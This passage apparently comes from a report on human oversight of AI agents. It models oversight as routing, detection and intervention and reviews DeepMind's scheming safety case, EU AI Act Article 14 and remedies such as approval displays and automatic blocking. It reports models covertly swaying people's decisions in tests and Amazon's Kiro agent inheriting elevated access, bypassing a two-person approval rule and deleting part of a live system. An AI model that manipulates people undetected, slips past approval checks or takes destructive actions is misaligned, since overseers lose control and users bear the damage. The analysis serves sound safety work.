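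Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, concluded that this human baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". The published case did not give enough detail to fill in any branch of the event tree:

| Stage | What the published case left out |
|---|---|
| Routing | Who reviews what, who can approve it, and when an action goes to someone more senior |
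| Detection | Evidence that reviewers could keep up with the volume of the AI's work and understand it |
| Effect | How quickly someone could intervene, and how they would shut the system down |

DeepMind's own tests gave some reason to doubt detection. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being caught. If real decisions were equally easy to sway, the detection probability d could be at most 44% to 65%. The stop probability could be no higher than that, even with perfect routing and immediate effect.

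The reviewers also gave examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate harm, so they don't show how an AI that intended harm would behave. But they weaken the claim that ordinary oversight reliably stops severe harm, because a damaging change that people accept by mistake could also get through if someone made it on purpose.

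Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, deliberately looked for ways the system might be unsafe, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision. Their findings therefore show a gap in the published argument but do not show that oversight inside Google was weak.

Barrett and colleagues point out that if AI helps to write the monitoring software, logs and tests that people later use to oversee AI, a fault in the AI could weaken several stages at once, which a simple tree would miss. Multiplying r, d and e would still be valid if each figure accounted for the fault, but figures measured before the fault appeared would be too high.

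### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and guard against automation bias. The article refers to this last requirement as staying aware of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

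In the event tree, noticing anomalies and avoiding over-reliance relate to d, while overriding and reversing relate to e. Awareness of automation bias helps only if it leads people to catch more errors. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could train overseers to recognise the bias without measuring whether they catch more errors.

Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They add that an overseer must understand when action is necessary and have the control to take it. A provider could supply evidence for this by planting known errors and measuring r, d and e separately. The stop probability would cover the likelihood of harm but not its severity.

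Chiodo and colleagues read the word "effectively" as ruling out trivial monitoring, and object that the Act doesn't specify what should replace it. They draw a comparison with a 2023 ruling on the GDPR by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a credit score can count as a solely automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, even if a person at the lender makes the final choice. The ruling supports their view that a person's presence is not enough. But it leaves open that a veto can be effective, and a veto is enough when someone reliably sees and understands a dangerous command in time.

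They also object to blaming the overseer for failures that the design made likely. After the Uber crash, the safety driver faced criminal charges and the company did not. In the event tree's example, 935 of the 1,000 dangerous actions get through. An overseer blamed for all 935 would be blamed for 500 they were never shown.

Article 14 is not yet binding. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside both groups.

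### Comparing the remedies

Most proposed remedies try to improve detection, and the evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | Stage it mainly changes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better displays | Detection | An online experiment, plus reports of harm after poor prompts |
| Time to deliberate | Detection | Mostly discouraging experiments |
| Rotation of tasks | Detection | A flight simulation |
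| Role separation | Routing and detection | Argument, plus an incident in which a two-person rule failed |
| Automatic blocking | Adds a check before the person | Simulations and tests on real cases |

**Better displays.** The experiment appears in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained every invoice. Each person used one of four displays:

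| What the display showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

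Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence display's advantage over the log could be due to chance. Neither display did better than the other on dangers that depended on several linked steps.

People also rejected slightly more harmless requests with the better displays, but not enough to explain the improvement. Signal detection sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence display.

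In real work, far fewer than half of requests are malicious. If those sensitivities carried over to an ideal reviewer who faced one danger in 500 actions, with a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the better display would raise detection from about 11% to 34%, and the stop probability from about 5% to 16%. This is an extrapolation from 20 people per display, but it suggests that a better display could still help when dangers are rare. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts show that poor displays matter in the field, but they don't show that this particular display would fix the problem.

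More time to deliberate probably helps only when the reviewer has a check that can reveal the danger and knows how to interpret the result. People took longer with the log than with the consequence display but did not make better decisions. A forced delay did not help people find rare targets in visual searches, and 20 minutes of research did not help people improve on GPT-4's answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people ran tests but sometimes misread the evidence.

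Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. They cite a 1996 flight-simulation study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people noticed more of the automation's failures after taking a monitoring task back from it for ten minutes. If rotation kept every reviewer at the testers' early detection rate of 17%, the stop probability would still be only 8.1%. Rotation could do more for people who start out attentive, because their detection rate can fall further as they tire.

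Mitchell and colleagues also advise that the overseer should not benefit from the output they approve. A developer who wants an agent to finish its task has a reason to approve its commands that an independent reviewer lacks. But the independent reviewer may not know which database is live, so separating the two roles could make overseers more willing to reject an action but less able to tell when they should.

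The approval rule also has to apply to the agent. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, its Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed that requirement. The agent then deleted and recreated part of a system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Even a careful second approver could not have caught the problem, because the request never reached them.

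**Automatic blocking.** A guard that blocks dangerous actions by itself adds a branch before the person. If it stops a share b, the total becomes:

**b + (1 − b) × r × d × e**

In the experiment with paid testers, b was 0.89 for Anthropic's classifier, and the testers caught only about 5% of what it missed. With d = 0.05, r = 0.5 and e = 0.95, adding the person raises the total by about 0.3 percentage points. On real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, b was 0.83, which leaves more for a person to catch.

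The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tracks where each file's contents came from. In simulated attacks on two small AI models, blocking whatever it flagged or could not assess reduced the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the monitor had only part of the event record, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 77%. The paper suggests sending the uncertain cases to a person, with a clear statement of what information is missing. That would let some of the blocked harmless tasks go ahead, but it would make those cases depend on d.

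All of these remedies try to stop an action before it does harm. If users could instead undo half of the actions that got through, the share causing lasting harm would fall from 93.5% to about 47%, compared with 52.5% under perfect detection alone. But a way to undo actions has to exist before the agent acts, and the agent must not be able to remove it. PocketOS lost its backups in the same nine seconds as its database. Backups also can't take back an access token that someone else has copied.
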